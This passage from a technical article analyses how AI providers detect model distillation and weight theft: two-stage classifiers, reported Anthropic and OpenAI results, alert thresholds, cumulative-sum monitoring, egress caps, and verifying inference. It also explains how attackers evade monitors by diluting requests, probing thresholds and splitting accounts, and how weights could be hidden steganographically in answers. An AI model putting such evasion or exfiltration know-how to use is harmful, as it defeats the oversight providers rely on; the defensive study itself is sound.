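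An attack that gets past the first check never reaches the more accurate second one. Providers can make this less likely by lowering the first check's threshold, which adds little to the total. In the example, passing on 5% of requests instead of 2% raises the total from 1.6% to 2.5%. An attacker could also raise it by sending many borderline requests, but even if 20% of requests were passed on, the total would be only 7%.

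Anthropic published a design of this kind for a different problem, stopping Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used two classifiers, one that checked the request and one that scored the answer token by token and could stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that a model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. On 10,000 synthetic attack prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

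*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) added the two stages. It also replaced the separate check on answers with one that reads each answer together with the conversation, because attackers had learned to get answers that looked harmless alone. The new system used a fortieth of the compute needed to run the large classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Part of the saving comes from a *linear probe*, which takes a fixed weighted sum of numbers the model has already computed internally. This amounts to logistic regression on the model's internal state and takes almost no extra compute.

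By the formula, a fortyfold saving means c1/c2 + p = 1/40. If the saving came entirely from the two stages, the first stage must have passed fewer than 2.5% of exchanges to the second. The invented figures above give about a nineteenfold saving, so if anything they understate it.

A classifier for distillation can miss more attempts than one for weapons and still be useful. If it catches each attempt with probability d, and the provider closes an account at the first detection, the account makes an average of (1 − d)/d undetected attempts. That is 0.11 at a detection rate of 90%, and only one at 50%. The formula assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught, which is optimistic because an attacker who finds a wording that evades the classifier can reuse it from every account until someone notices.

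### Anthropic's results in October

On October 12, Anthropic published an early estimate that put the cut in harvested data at around 90 to 99%. That range is wide, because it means distillers still get anywhere from a hundredth to a tenth of what they used to.

Anthropic combined several measures, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of any one of them. Besides the restrictions on returned reasoning, 许 describes a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. It runs on Anthropic's main commercial models and has blocked several new kinds of attack, including the requests for translation. This is encouraging, because a classifier that recognised only the attacks in its training data would fail once attackers changed their wording. But it doesn't show how well the classifier will do against methods nobody has tried yet.

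Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after their attacks began. An average account in the campaign it attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba would have sent about two requests in two hours. Anthropic sets tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning.

Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for requests that its safeguards block, if the safeguard has a false positive rate below 0.1%. Charging matters more as the classifier improves. If a request costs $0.05 and one attempt in 500 succeeds, an attacker pays $25 for each trace when blocked requests are charged, compared with $0.05 when they are free. Honest customers also pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake.

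According to 许, Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. Distillers are paying customers, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to do nothing. It also has a reason to publicise its success, because it wants other companies to adopt similar defences so that distillers can't move to a less protected model.

### OpenAI's results in November

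OpenAI published its own results on November 20, in a post that reports resistance to reasoning extraction separately from campaign detection. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the fullest account of the tests. OpenAI used six AI models as attackers. The models had access only to what an outside user would see, and they changed their methods in response to the target's replies.

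| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These success rates are averages over six attackers. If each successful attack yielded one trace, an attacker who wanted 10,000 traces from earlier requests would have needed about 18,500 attacks on the older model and would need 5 million on the newer one. Targeting the current request now takes fewer attacks, about 1.1 million. That is still a very large improvement, but one of the six attackers may do much better than the average, and a real operator would use the best one.

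The two columns differ in both the model and its safeguards, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the gap in results. OpenAI has begun to add some of the new safeguards to GPT-6 Astra. Testing that model again would separate the two effects.

The results also combine different kinds of defence. OpenAI used past successful attacks to train the model to refuse requests for its reasoning while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. It also put classifiers on the requests and answers, and changed the API to drop reasoning when the conversation has been altered. All of these lower the attacks' success rate, but not all of them help to raise an alert.

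When a classifier blocks a request, it produces a score and a record that the alerting system can use. When the model itself refuses, the service records the refusal like any other answer, so an account could make 500 failed attempts without anyone noticing unless something counts the refusals. The API's check produces a clear record but makes a poor alert, because legitimate programs routinely edit their conversations. A provider that wants early warning should therefore log why each attempt failed, since failed attempts come before the loss.

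### Harvesting that no longer shows

A provider can count only the harvesting it recognises, so its figures can overstate how much new defences have reduced harvesting. Suppose distillers used to take 100 units of data, of which the provider detected 80%, or 80 units. After the provider introduces new defences, they take 20 units by methods it mostly fails to recognise, and it detects 8%, or 1.6 units. The provider observes a 98% fall in harvesting, when the true fall is 80%.

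This could happen in at least three ways. If Anthropic uses the same classifier to block extraction and to measure it, every attempt that fools the classifier goes uncounted. Distillers may also have moved to accounts that Anthropic hasn't linked to them, or switched to a kind of data that the figure leaves out. Anthropic's post refers to the amount of data harvested, but Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a narrower measure, "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". That number would fall to zero if distillers collected ordinary answers instead of hidden reasoning.

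Much of the fall is probably real, because the check on returned reasoning works even on attackers Anthropic has never noticed, and the lost revenue suggests that the check turned away a lot of traffic. Neither fact shows how much got through. Anthropic could find out more by searching the last 30 days of stored text for earlier uses of each extraction method it discovers. If these searches keep finding a lot of harvesting, the original estimate was too low.

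OpenAI's test avoids the problem because the testers launched every attack themselves and so knew about all of them. But it covers only attacks that six models generated, and it can't measure what real distillers are taking. Neither company's figure gives the share of real extraction attempts that the company detects.

### Whether hiding the reasoning protects the ability

The value of withholding the exact reasoning depends on how much worse a student model performs without it. 许 reports that in Anthropic's evaluation, a student trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Using summaries made the extraction substantially less effective but did not prevent it.

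OpenAI trained two copies of one model on records of programming and defensive security work, one with summaries and the other with full traces. It then tested both on two cybersecurity benchmarks, before and after a little reinforcement learning, with various limits on the length of their reasoning.

| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Thinking limit | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
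| ExploitBench | No | Largest, about 520,000 tokens | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | Yes | Largest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | Yes | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | No | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Yes | Largest | 30.6% | 38.4% |

日本時事新聞 reports that full traces were better every time with the largest limit. With the small limit, the student trained on summaries did better, perhaps because the student trained on full traces had learned to think at length and reached the limit before finishing. The table also shows that an attacker can make up for missing traces with reinforcement learning. On both benchmarks, the student trained on summaries with some reinforcement learning beat the student trained on full traces without any.

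*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers usually test defences straight after distillation, as though the attacker would then stop training. In the paper's experiments, simple attacks used data that was easy to get from existing APIs, yet after reinforcement learning they had improved the student models' reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden traces. The paper concludes that a defence probably fails if it leaks enough for the attacker to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

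That conflicts with OpenAI's result, in which a gap remained after reinforcement learning. OpenAI used only a little reinforcement learning, and more might have closed the gap. But it may not have, since the gap on ExploitBench grew from 6.4 to 9.8 points. Javaheri and colleagues finished their work before GPT-6.2 came out, but the newer safeguards still leave the attacker with answers and summaries. Hiding the reasoning therefore probably makes a good copy more expensive but doesn't prevent one. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences that examine batches of requests could be more effective. The tests and account links in the previous sections do this.

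### The burden on legitimate developers

Many legitimate programs edit earlier parts of a conversation. To save tokens, an agent that works on software for hours may replace old messages with a summary, cut long tool results or change its instructions partway through. Under the new rules, each of these edits can discard the reasoning that follows it. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and may produce a worse answer. OpenAI advises developers either to add only to the end of a conversation or to shorten it with OpenAI's compression tool, which preserves the later reasoning. Developers whose programs don't already work this way have to rewrite them.

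Classifier errors also affect some developers more than others. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a developer whose agent makes 200 requests to finish a task has an 18% chance of having at least one blocked, if errors are random. They probably aren't, because someone who is debugging an agent and keeps asking why it did what it did will look more like a distiller than someone who is translating menus. Anthropic gives an upper limit for its errors, but OpenAI's post gave no false positive rate, so developers can't tell how many legitimate requests OpenAI blocked to reach 0.2%.

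Since November 20, OpenAI has required prior review and approval for resellers, meaning services that connect third parties directly to its models. Companies that only build a model into their own app are exempt. The rule should make the transfer stations easier to close, but it also delays small, honest aggregators.

O'Shei, a software developer, objects to hiding the reasoning. Users pay for those tokens, he argues, and the reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. If the people running the agent can't read it, a faulty process may run longer and delete something important. Summaries partly answer this objection, since they should reveal an agent that has openly changed its goal, but they may omit the small detail that would have worried an engineer. The provider can read the full trace and could watch for such signs on the customer's behalf,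 but it doesn't know what the customer wants left alone unless the instructions say so.

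## Setting the alert threshold

Anthropic's extraction classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one harmless request in 1,000. That rate is tolerable when each mistake denies one customer one answer, but it would overwhelm a team that had to investigate every flag. Suppose, for illustration, that a service handles a billion requests a day, that 1 in 100,000 is hostile, and that a detector flags 95% of hostile requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 hostile requests and 999,990 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged requests that are hostile, would be 9,500 / 1,009,490, or about 0.9%.

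The share of items that are hostile is the *base rate*, π. If d is the detection rate and f the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Improving d hardly helps when π is this small. Even a detector that caught every hostile request would have a precision of only 1%. For half the alerts to be real, f has to fall to about πd, which here is 1 in 105,000, roughly a hundredth of the detector's actual false-positive rate.

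Axelsson made this argument about break-ins to ordinary computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The paper imagines a network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised one false alarm per 100,000 records, only two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before it is wrong half the time.

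### Requests, windows, accounts or clusters

The number of false alarms also depends on what the provider scores. In the next table, the 10,000 hostile requests come from 400 accounts, which send 25 each and form four clusters of 100. Every detector except the one for windows flags 95% of hostile items and 0.1% of harmless ones.

| Unit scored | Units a day | Hostile units | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
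|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1 billion | 10,000 | 9,500 | 999,990 | 0.9% |
| Window of 1,500 mixed requests | 667,000 | 9,900 | 10 | 657 | 1.5% |
| Account | 20 million | 400 | 380 | 20,000 | 1.9% |
| Linked cluster | 10,000 | 4 | 3.8 | 10 | 28% |

Windows do badly because a typical hostile window contains one hostile prompt among 1,500. The detector can't tell that window from any other, so its ten real alerts were due to chance.

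Scoring accounts cuts false alerts from a million to 20,000, but precision only doubles. Grouping reduces the number of hostile units as well as harmless ones, so precision rises only if the hostile requests are more concentrated than the rest. Scoring clusters improves precision much more because honest customers rarely form them. The table understates this advantage, since 2,500 requests contain far more evidence than one and should allow a lower false positive rate. But the provider has to wait for those requests to arrive and link the accounts correctly, and the attacker keeps the answers received in the meantime.

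### A threshold from the costs of mistakes

Whatever the unit, moving the threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks, and the right balance depends on what each costs. Suppose that examining a harmless account costs C_f and missing a hostile one costs C_m. If the evidence gives an account a probability p of being hostile, staying silent costs p × C_m on average and raising an alert costs (1 − p) × C_f. The provider should therefore raise an alert when

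p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers decisions in which different errors have different costs. If a false alarm costs $50 and a miss costs $5,000, an account is worth examining when it has at least about a 1% chance of being hostile.

Detectors often produce a score that isn't a probability. In that case, the provider can compare the total cost at several thresholds. These figures are for a million accounts, 20 of them hostile.

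| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | False alarms | Missed accounts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | $55,000 |
| Middle | 80% | 0.01% | 100 | 4 | $25,000 |
| High | 50% | 0.001% | 10 | 10 | $50,500 |

The middle threshold is cheapest. If a miss cost $50,000, the low threshold would be cheapest, at $100,000, compared with $205,000 for the middle and $500,500 for the high. The low threshold would also be cheapest if there were ten times as many attacks. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, likewise choose a detector's setting based on the costs of mistakes and how hostile its environment is. A provider that copies another company's threshold therefore also copies that company's guess about how often attacks happen.

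*Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* argues that tuning by cost is confusing and ineffective unless someone chooses the cost ratio carefully. That is a serious problem for model extraction, because nobody knows what a partial copy of a model is worth to a competitor. The provider may not need a precise figure, though. In the example, the middle threshold is cheapest whenever a miss costs between $750 and $15,000. The calculation also treats a miss as a single event, which is harder to fix. If the detector misses an extraction campaign today, the campaign keeps collecting answers tomorrow, and the detector gets another chance to catch it.

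### A threshold from the number of analysts

Many security teams choose a threshold based on how many alerts they can examine. If 20 analysts each handle 20 alerts a day, they can examine 400 a day. On a service with 20 million accounts and the same base rate, the high threshold in the table would produce 400 alerts, 200 real and 200 false, which matches their capacity.

The middle threshold would be cheaper overall, but it would produce 2,320 alerts a day and need 96 more analysts. By the table's costs, those analysts would still save more than they cost, since the high threshold costs $510,000 a day more across the whole service. Comparing the two methods therefore shows how much a staff shortage costs.

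Checking that a threshold really has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 takes a lot of harmless data. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a method called *conformal risk control*. It picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

(n / (n + 1)) × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of harmless examples, R is the share of them that set off the alarm, and ε is the false alarm rate that the operator will accept. Even if no example sets off the alarm, an ε of 1 in 100,000 requires 99,999 examples. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples, and only if future traffic resembles them.

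A fixed quota also doesn't grow when attacks do. If ten campaigns start in one week, the analysts still see 400 alerts a day. An attacker can fill the queue with conspicuous decoy accounts, and the team may then raise its threshold just as the real campaign begins. Axelsson recalls old advice that a burglar should tackle an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to it going off by mistake.

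### Adding up evidence over time

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting makes sense when each signal is weak but signals keep coming. The provider then needs a rule for how much evidence is enough to act on.

In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, working on quality control in factories, proposed raising an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside set limits. This catches large faults but wastes the evidence in earlier measurements, as Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, explain. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead, now called the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM:

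S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log(f1(x_t) / f0(x_t))), starting from S_0 = 0

Here x_t is the latest observation, f0(x) is its probability in normal traffic, f1(x) is its probability during an attack, and the logarithm is natural. An observation that is more likely during an attack raises the sum S_t, and one that is more likely in normal traffic lowers it. The system raises an alert when S_t reaches a threshold h. The maximum with zero keeps the sum from going negative, so a customer's years of good behaviour can't offset evidence of a later attack.

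Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of normal requests and 2% of requests in an extraction campaign. Each flagged request adds log(0.02 / 0.001) = 3.0 to the sum, and each unflagged request adds log(0.98 / 0.999) = -0.019. An account's first flag therefore raises its sum from 0 to 3.0. If 50 unflagged requests follow, the sum falls to 2.0, and a second flag raises it to 5.0. Without a second flag, the sum would return to zero about 156 requests after the first. Honest customers get flagged too, but their flags are usually far enough apart that the sum returns to zero in between.

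### How long the sum takes to raise an alert

With a threshold of h, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h observations. To average no more than one false alarm per million requests, the provider can set h = log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8.

The delay after an attack starts depends on how fast the sum climbs. Its average gain per observation during an attack is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how different the attack distribution is from the normal one:

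D = Σ f1(x) × log(f1(x) / f0(x))

where the sum runs over all possible values of x. In the example there are two, flagged and unflagged:

D = 0.02 × log(0.02 / 0.001) + 0.98 × log(0.98 / 0.999) ≈ 0.0411

The sum has to climb h = 13.8 at about D = 0.0411 per request, so the delay is about h / D ≈ 336 requests. The classifier flags six or seven of those requests. This delay is close to the best possible, because when false alarms must be far apart, no detector can have an average delay much less than log γ / D, where γ is the required average time to a false alarm. Gary Lorden proved a bound of this kind in 1971.

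The two formulas show that a provider should focus on improving the classifier, which affects the delay far more than the threshold does. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer raises h from 13.8 to 18.4 and lengthens the delay by a third. Improving the classifier so that it flags 20% of attack requests instead of 2%, with the same false positive rate, raises D to 0.88 and cuts the delay from 336 requests to 16.

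The method can be very fast when the evidence is strong. *SweepSketch* (2026) uses it to detect carpet bombing, a flood of traffic spread over many addresses in a network. The event it looks for occurs on 3.45% of harmless packets and 90% of attacking ones, so each packet provides about 66 times as much evidence as a request in the example. The sum can cross its threshold on the second packet.

The minimum of e^h underestimates the average time to a false alarm. In the worked example, the true average is above 60 million requests, because reaching 13.8 takes at least five flags close together. A provider that calculated this average for its own detector, usually by simulation, could lower h to about 9.7 and still average a million requests between false alarms, which would reduce the delay to about 236 requests.

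A false alarm can also come much sooner than average. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution. If the average is a million requests, there is about a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 105,000.

### Watching a million accounts at once

Suppose a provider runs a separate sum for each of a million accounts, and each account sends 1,000 requests a day. If each sum averages one false alarm per million requests, an account produces a false alarm every 1,000 days on average, and the million accounts together produce about 1,000 a day.

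To bring the total back to one false alarm every 1,000 days, the provider has to make each account's false alarms a million times rarer. The average time between them must rise to a trillion requests, so h doubles to 27.6 and the delay doubles to about 672 requests. If the provider accepts ten false alarms a day, h is 18.4 and the delay is 448 requests. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, watching a million accounts adds little delay for accounts that send thousands of requests.

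Waiting for more requests before alerting takes much longer when an account sends few a day. The average account in the campaign that Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba sent about 26 requests a day. If its requests behaved like those in the example, a delay of 672 requests would last 26 days, and the 25,000 accounts would have collected 16.8 million of their 28.8 million answers by then. An account that sends 26 requests and never returns has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of reaching even the lower threshold of 13.8.

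The provider can avoid this wait if it links the accounts first. A cluster of 1,000 such accounts sends 26,000 requests a day, so a single sum for the whole cluster would cover 672 requests in 37 minutes. The sum works equally well for any number of accounts, provided all the requests belong to the attack. If half the accounts in the cluster are honest, the evidence per request falls by more than half.

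With so many sums running, the provider may care more about the share of alerts that are false than about the number of false alarms. Statisticians call the expected share the *false discovery rate*. Keeping it low forever is very hard, because a CUSUM eventually raises an alert even if no account is ever hostile, and every alert is then false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) proposes a measure called *error over patience*, which allows more error the longer the monitoring runs. This seems a sensible compromise for a service that will run for years.

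### Change detection for language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, mostly within a single conversation or answer. *SafeDream* (2026) keeps a cumulative sum of risk scores over the turns of a conversation to catch attackers who work towards a forbidden request in small steps. When the sum is high but below the threshold, the system runs a check that takes more compute. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds up how unpredictable each token in a single prompt is, to find the point where a harmless opening ends and text that an attacker has optimised to break the model's rules begins.

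Evidence can accumulate very quickly at this scale. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the token at which a model starts making things up, and estimates a divergence of about 3.5 per token, 85 times the figure in the extraction example. The good results in this literature therefore don't carry over directly to extraction, where an attacker's request may look almost the same as a customer's.

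A running total is not always better than a simple threshold. Schirmer and colleagues compared a single calibrated threshold with more elaborate sequential tests, on wrong answers to maths problems and on harmful conversations. On the maths problems, the sequential tests caught more of the wrong answers, but much later than the simple threshold, which caught the ones it did about halfway through the answer. The quality of the underlying score also made a large difference. The monitors caught nearly everything with a classifier trained for the task, but less than 80% with a general-purpose one. A single threshold suits a fault that shows clearly at one moment, but distillation may never produce such a moment.

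*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested alarms on extraction itself by inserting campaigns of 50 accounts into traffic from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Each week the detector looked for a group of accounts whose prompts leaned towards the same topics. One of the two alarm rules compared raised an alarm in any week whose score exceeded a 1% threshold. In the first week, it caught campaigns built from a set of maths problems, but a quarter of the harmless runs set off a false alarm within 16 weeks.

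The other rule was *anytime-valid*, meaning the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit α however long the monitoring lasts. Such a test multiplies the evidence together and raises an alert when the product reaches 1/α. For a limit of 1%, that is 100, or 4.6 on a natural-log scale. Khilar's calibration history was so short that a single week could add at most about 2.2, so even a blatant campaign took three weeks to detect. A small model that Khilar trained on each campaign's answers had gained 8.8 points on a school maths test by the first week and 12.7 by the third.

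The delay came from the shortage of past data, not the attack's subtlety, and a large provider could shorten it by using a longer history or shorter periods. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) applies the same kind of rule to a model's individual responses and sets the alarm threshold at log 200, or about 5.3. None of its 1,000 resampled harmless streams for each model set off the alarm, while a fixed alarm rule often raised false alarms.

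### When normal traffic changes

All these guarantees assume that the provider knows what normal traffic looks like. Suppose it launches a coding tool whose built-in instructions trigger the classifier, so that the tool's users get flags on 1% of requests instead of 0.1%. In the worked example, the sum rises on average whenever more than 0.64% of requests are flagged. Every user of the tool would therefore reach the threshold of 13.8 after about 1,260 requests, and the analysts would get a flood of false alerts.

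New customers cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. A hospital that joins the service may send only medical questions, which look unusual compared with the average customer's. The provider has no history for the account, so it has to use the history of similar customers, if it has any.

Khilar found that thresholds set once on early weeks, to go off in 1% of harmless weeks, went off in 12% of later harmless weeks. Generating artificial harmless traffic by shuffling individual accounts didn't help, because shuffling breaks up the coincidences that cause false alarms, such as a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problem. A campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week, so the threshold has to reflect those groups.

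Recalibrating on whole past weeks worked better. Khilar compared each week's traffic with the four weeks before it and set the threshold from earlier weeks scored the same way. Even then, only one of the detectors in the first comparison kept its false alarm rate near 1%, at 0.7%, while the MMD test's rate reached 11.6%. Khilar then froze the methods and ran them once on 17 later weeks. The main detectors had false alarm rates of 1.8 to 1.9%, and Khilar advises providers to plan for about twice the rate they aim for.

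When estimating a false-alarm rate, the number of weeks tested matters more than the number of tests. Khilar recorded no false alarms in 960 windows, which would normally mean a true rate below about 0.3%. But the windows came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week aren't independent because they share the same news, deadlines and fashions. If each week counts as one test, the true rate could be as high as 12%. Thousands of clean tests from a single month are therefore weak evidence of how a vendor's system will perform the next month.

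Recalibration can't remove alarms about honest behaviour that resembles an attack. Harmless groups that ran a maths benchmark from 3 or 10 accounts set off one of Khilar's detectors in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. The provider has to recognise such customers another way, such as by asking them.

Frequent updates also let an attacker influence what the provider treats as normal, as with the MMD test's reference pool. Khilar simulated a campaign that grew slowly through the eight weeks of calibration. One detector caught 95% of campaigns that started suddenly but 12% of those that grew slowly. A 1% threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, so once more than 1% of those scores include the attack, the attack's scores determine the threshold.

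Comparing traffic with an old, frozen reference instead of a recent one helps somewhat. In Khilar's test, it raised detection of the slow campaign from 12% to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5.2%. An old reference contains no traffic from a new campaign, but any legitimate change since then also looks suspicious. Before accepting a large rise in the threshold, providers could at least check which accounts caused it.

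Product launches make the threshold especially hard to set, because the provider has a good reason to make the alarm less sensitive just when it knows least about normal use. Distillers may also switch to the new product immediately, as MiniMax did with a new Claude model. It would be safer to keep the old threshold for accounts that the launch doesn't affect and to send the extra alerts about the new product to a separate queue.

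### Attackers who look for the threshold

An attacker can find a threshold by experiment. Suppose it opens seven accounts and makes half of the first account's requests hostile. If the provider closes that account within a week, the attacker lowers the hostile share to a quarter on the next one, and if not, raises it to three-quarters. Seven such steps would locate a fixed limit to within about one percentage point. Chance makes the real search slower, and a provider can slow it further by closing accounts in batches, so that the attacker can't tell which behaviour led to which ban, but the delay lets the attacker collect more answers.

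An attacker who knows the limit can stay under it by mixing in harmless requests. The next table uses the worked example again, with h = 13.8, assuming that the provider tunes the sum to each mixture.

| Hostile share of requests | Requests that get a flag | Requests before the alert | Hostile requests among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 336 | 336 |
| 50% | 1.05% | 910 | 450 |
| 25% | 0.58% | 2,600 | 650 |
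| 10% | 0.29% | 11,600 | 1,160 |

Diluting the attack to 10% gets the attacker about 3.5 times as many useful answers before the alert, but it also requires more than 10,000 requests that the attacker doesn't want. This deters an attacker who pays per request. It deters a reseller much less, because other customers supply the harmless requests and pay for them.

A sum tuned only to the undiluted attack falls on average while fewer than 0.64% of requests carry a flag, so the attacker in the third row might never trigger an alert. The usual remedy is to run several sums side by side, each tuned to a different flag rate, and alert when any of them crosses its threshold. With four sums, adding log 4 (about 1.4) to each threshold keeps the false-alarm guarantee and delays detection of an undiluted attack by only about 34 requests.

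*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) studies an attacker who knows the false alarm rate the defender accepts. This attacker can behave so close to normally that the detection delay grows in proportion to the time between false alarms, instead of its logarithm. A defender who makes false alarms a hundred times rarer then takes a hundred times longer to detect the attack. But to achieve this, the attacker must behave more normally as false alarms become rarer, which limits what they can gain from each request.

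Khilar puts a number on that limit. If a share p of ordinary requests already exercises the skill the attacker wants, then over n requests the attacker can add only about

√(2p(1 − p) × n × log(1/α))

useful ones before an ideal monitor with a false alarm limit of α would notice. In the WildChat data p was 1.48%. Over twelve weeks of 1,640 requests, with α at 1%, the formula allows about 51 extra useful requests on top of the 291 that ordinary users would have sent anyway. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves a similar bound for AI agents, in which the excess of harmful events before an alarm grows at most with the square root of the number of tasks.

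Because of the square root, sending four times as many requests on any one stream allows only twice as many extra useful ones, which favours the defender. But the formula holds only if the monitor knows which accounts to watch together. If an attacker splits the work among 100 groups of accounts that the provider fails to link, each group gets its own allowance of 51. Detection was harder in practice in Khilar's experiments. Inserted accounts made up 14 to 50% of all accounts in the main tests, and when their share fell to 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms near the intended rate.

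## Detecting theft of model weights and stolen access keys

An attacker who distils a model has to keep sending requests, and each one gives the provider another chance to notice. Stolen weight files can be run on private machines, where the provider can't monitor their use or enforce its safeguards, so an alert has to come before the files leave the provider's systems. A thief with a stolen access key still sends requests to the provider's endpoint, but they appear to come from a trusted customer.

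### Limits on outgoing data

The weights of a large model take up a lot of space, which helps the defender. If the provider caps the flow of data out of the network that holds them, a thief needs at least the size of the file divided by the cap. For a model of 2 terabytes:

| Cap on total outgoing data | Time to take the weights |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours |
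| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days |

A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights first. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the model slightly worse but cuts 23 days to less than six.

The cap also has to cover the whole network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server could send 10 megabytes a second, the attacker could copy all 2 terabytes in 20 seconds.

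A low cap on outgoing data gives an alarm time to work. Suppose a storage server that holds the weights normally sends out 50 megabytes of status reports a day, and the provider sets an alarm at 500 megabytes. A thief sending out 1 megabyte a second would trigger the alarm in about eight minutes, after copying 0.025% of the weight file.

Servers that answer customers are harder to watch because they send out a lot of data legitimately. Suppose 100 servers each send 50 gigabytes of answers a day, give or take 5. A thief could take an extra 5 gigabytes a day from each without any of them looking unusual, and would have the whole file in four days. The provider can catch this by checking whether each server sends more data than its answers account for, which a busy day alone would not cause.

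### What Anthropic has put in place

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as one of more than 100 new security measures. The controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold its model weights. Its security systems can also block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that an attacker would find it very difficult to take the weights unnoticed, even after compromising much of its network. It didn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies.

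Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a second control that makes alerts easier to write. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The approval expires automatically. Any access without a matching approval is then suspicious, however small.

Anthropic designed these measures to defend against criminal groups, corporate spies and employees without access to the weights. It excluded state attackers who target the company specifically. On a five-level scale that the research institute RAND published in 2024, these measures are roughly level 3, which should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the most capable institutions, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. Rinberg and colleagues intend their method to help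 raise security from level 3 to level 4 on the same scale.

The strictest limit is an *air gap*, meaning no connection to outside networks. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some inference systems in isolation soon. But a model that serves customers can't be completely cut off, because it has to send them its answers.

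### Hiding the weights inside answers

An attacker can hide stolen data in those answers. Suppose the attacker controls the server that runs the model, and the model is almost equally likely to write "big" or "large" next. The attacker's software outputs "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice who poses as a customer collects the answers and decodes the bits. Hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary is called *steganography*. A reader wouldn't notice the message, and it wouldn't trigger a bandwidth alarm, because the text reads normally and the amount of outgoing data doesn't change.

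Rinberg and colleagues detect it by recomputing the model's answers. A language model picks each token partly at random, but a starting number called the *seed* determines the random choices, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get the same answer. The check has four steps.

1. The service logs each prompt and answer with its seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks a random sample of the logged answers.
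3. It feeds each prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and works out which token the seed should have produced at every position. It can do this for the whole answer in one pass, which is several times more efficient than writing the answer again.
4. It scores every token that differs, and the security team reviews large discrepancies.

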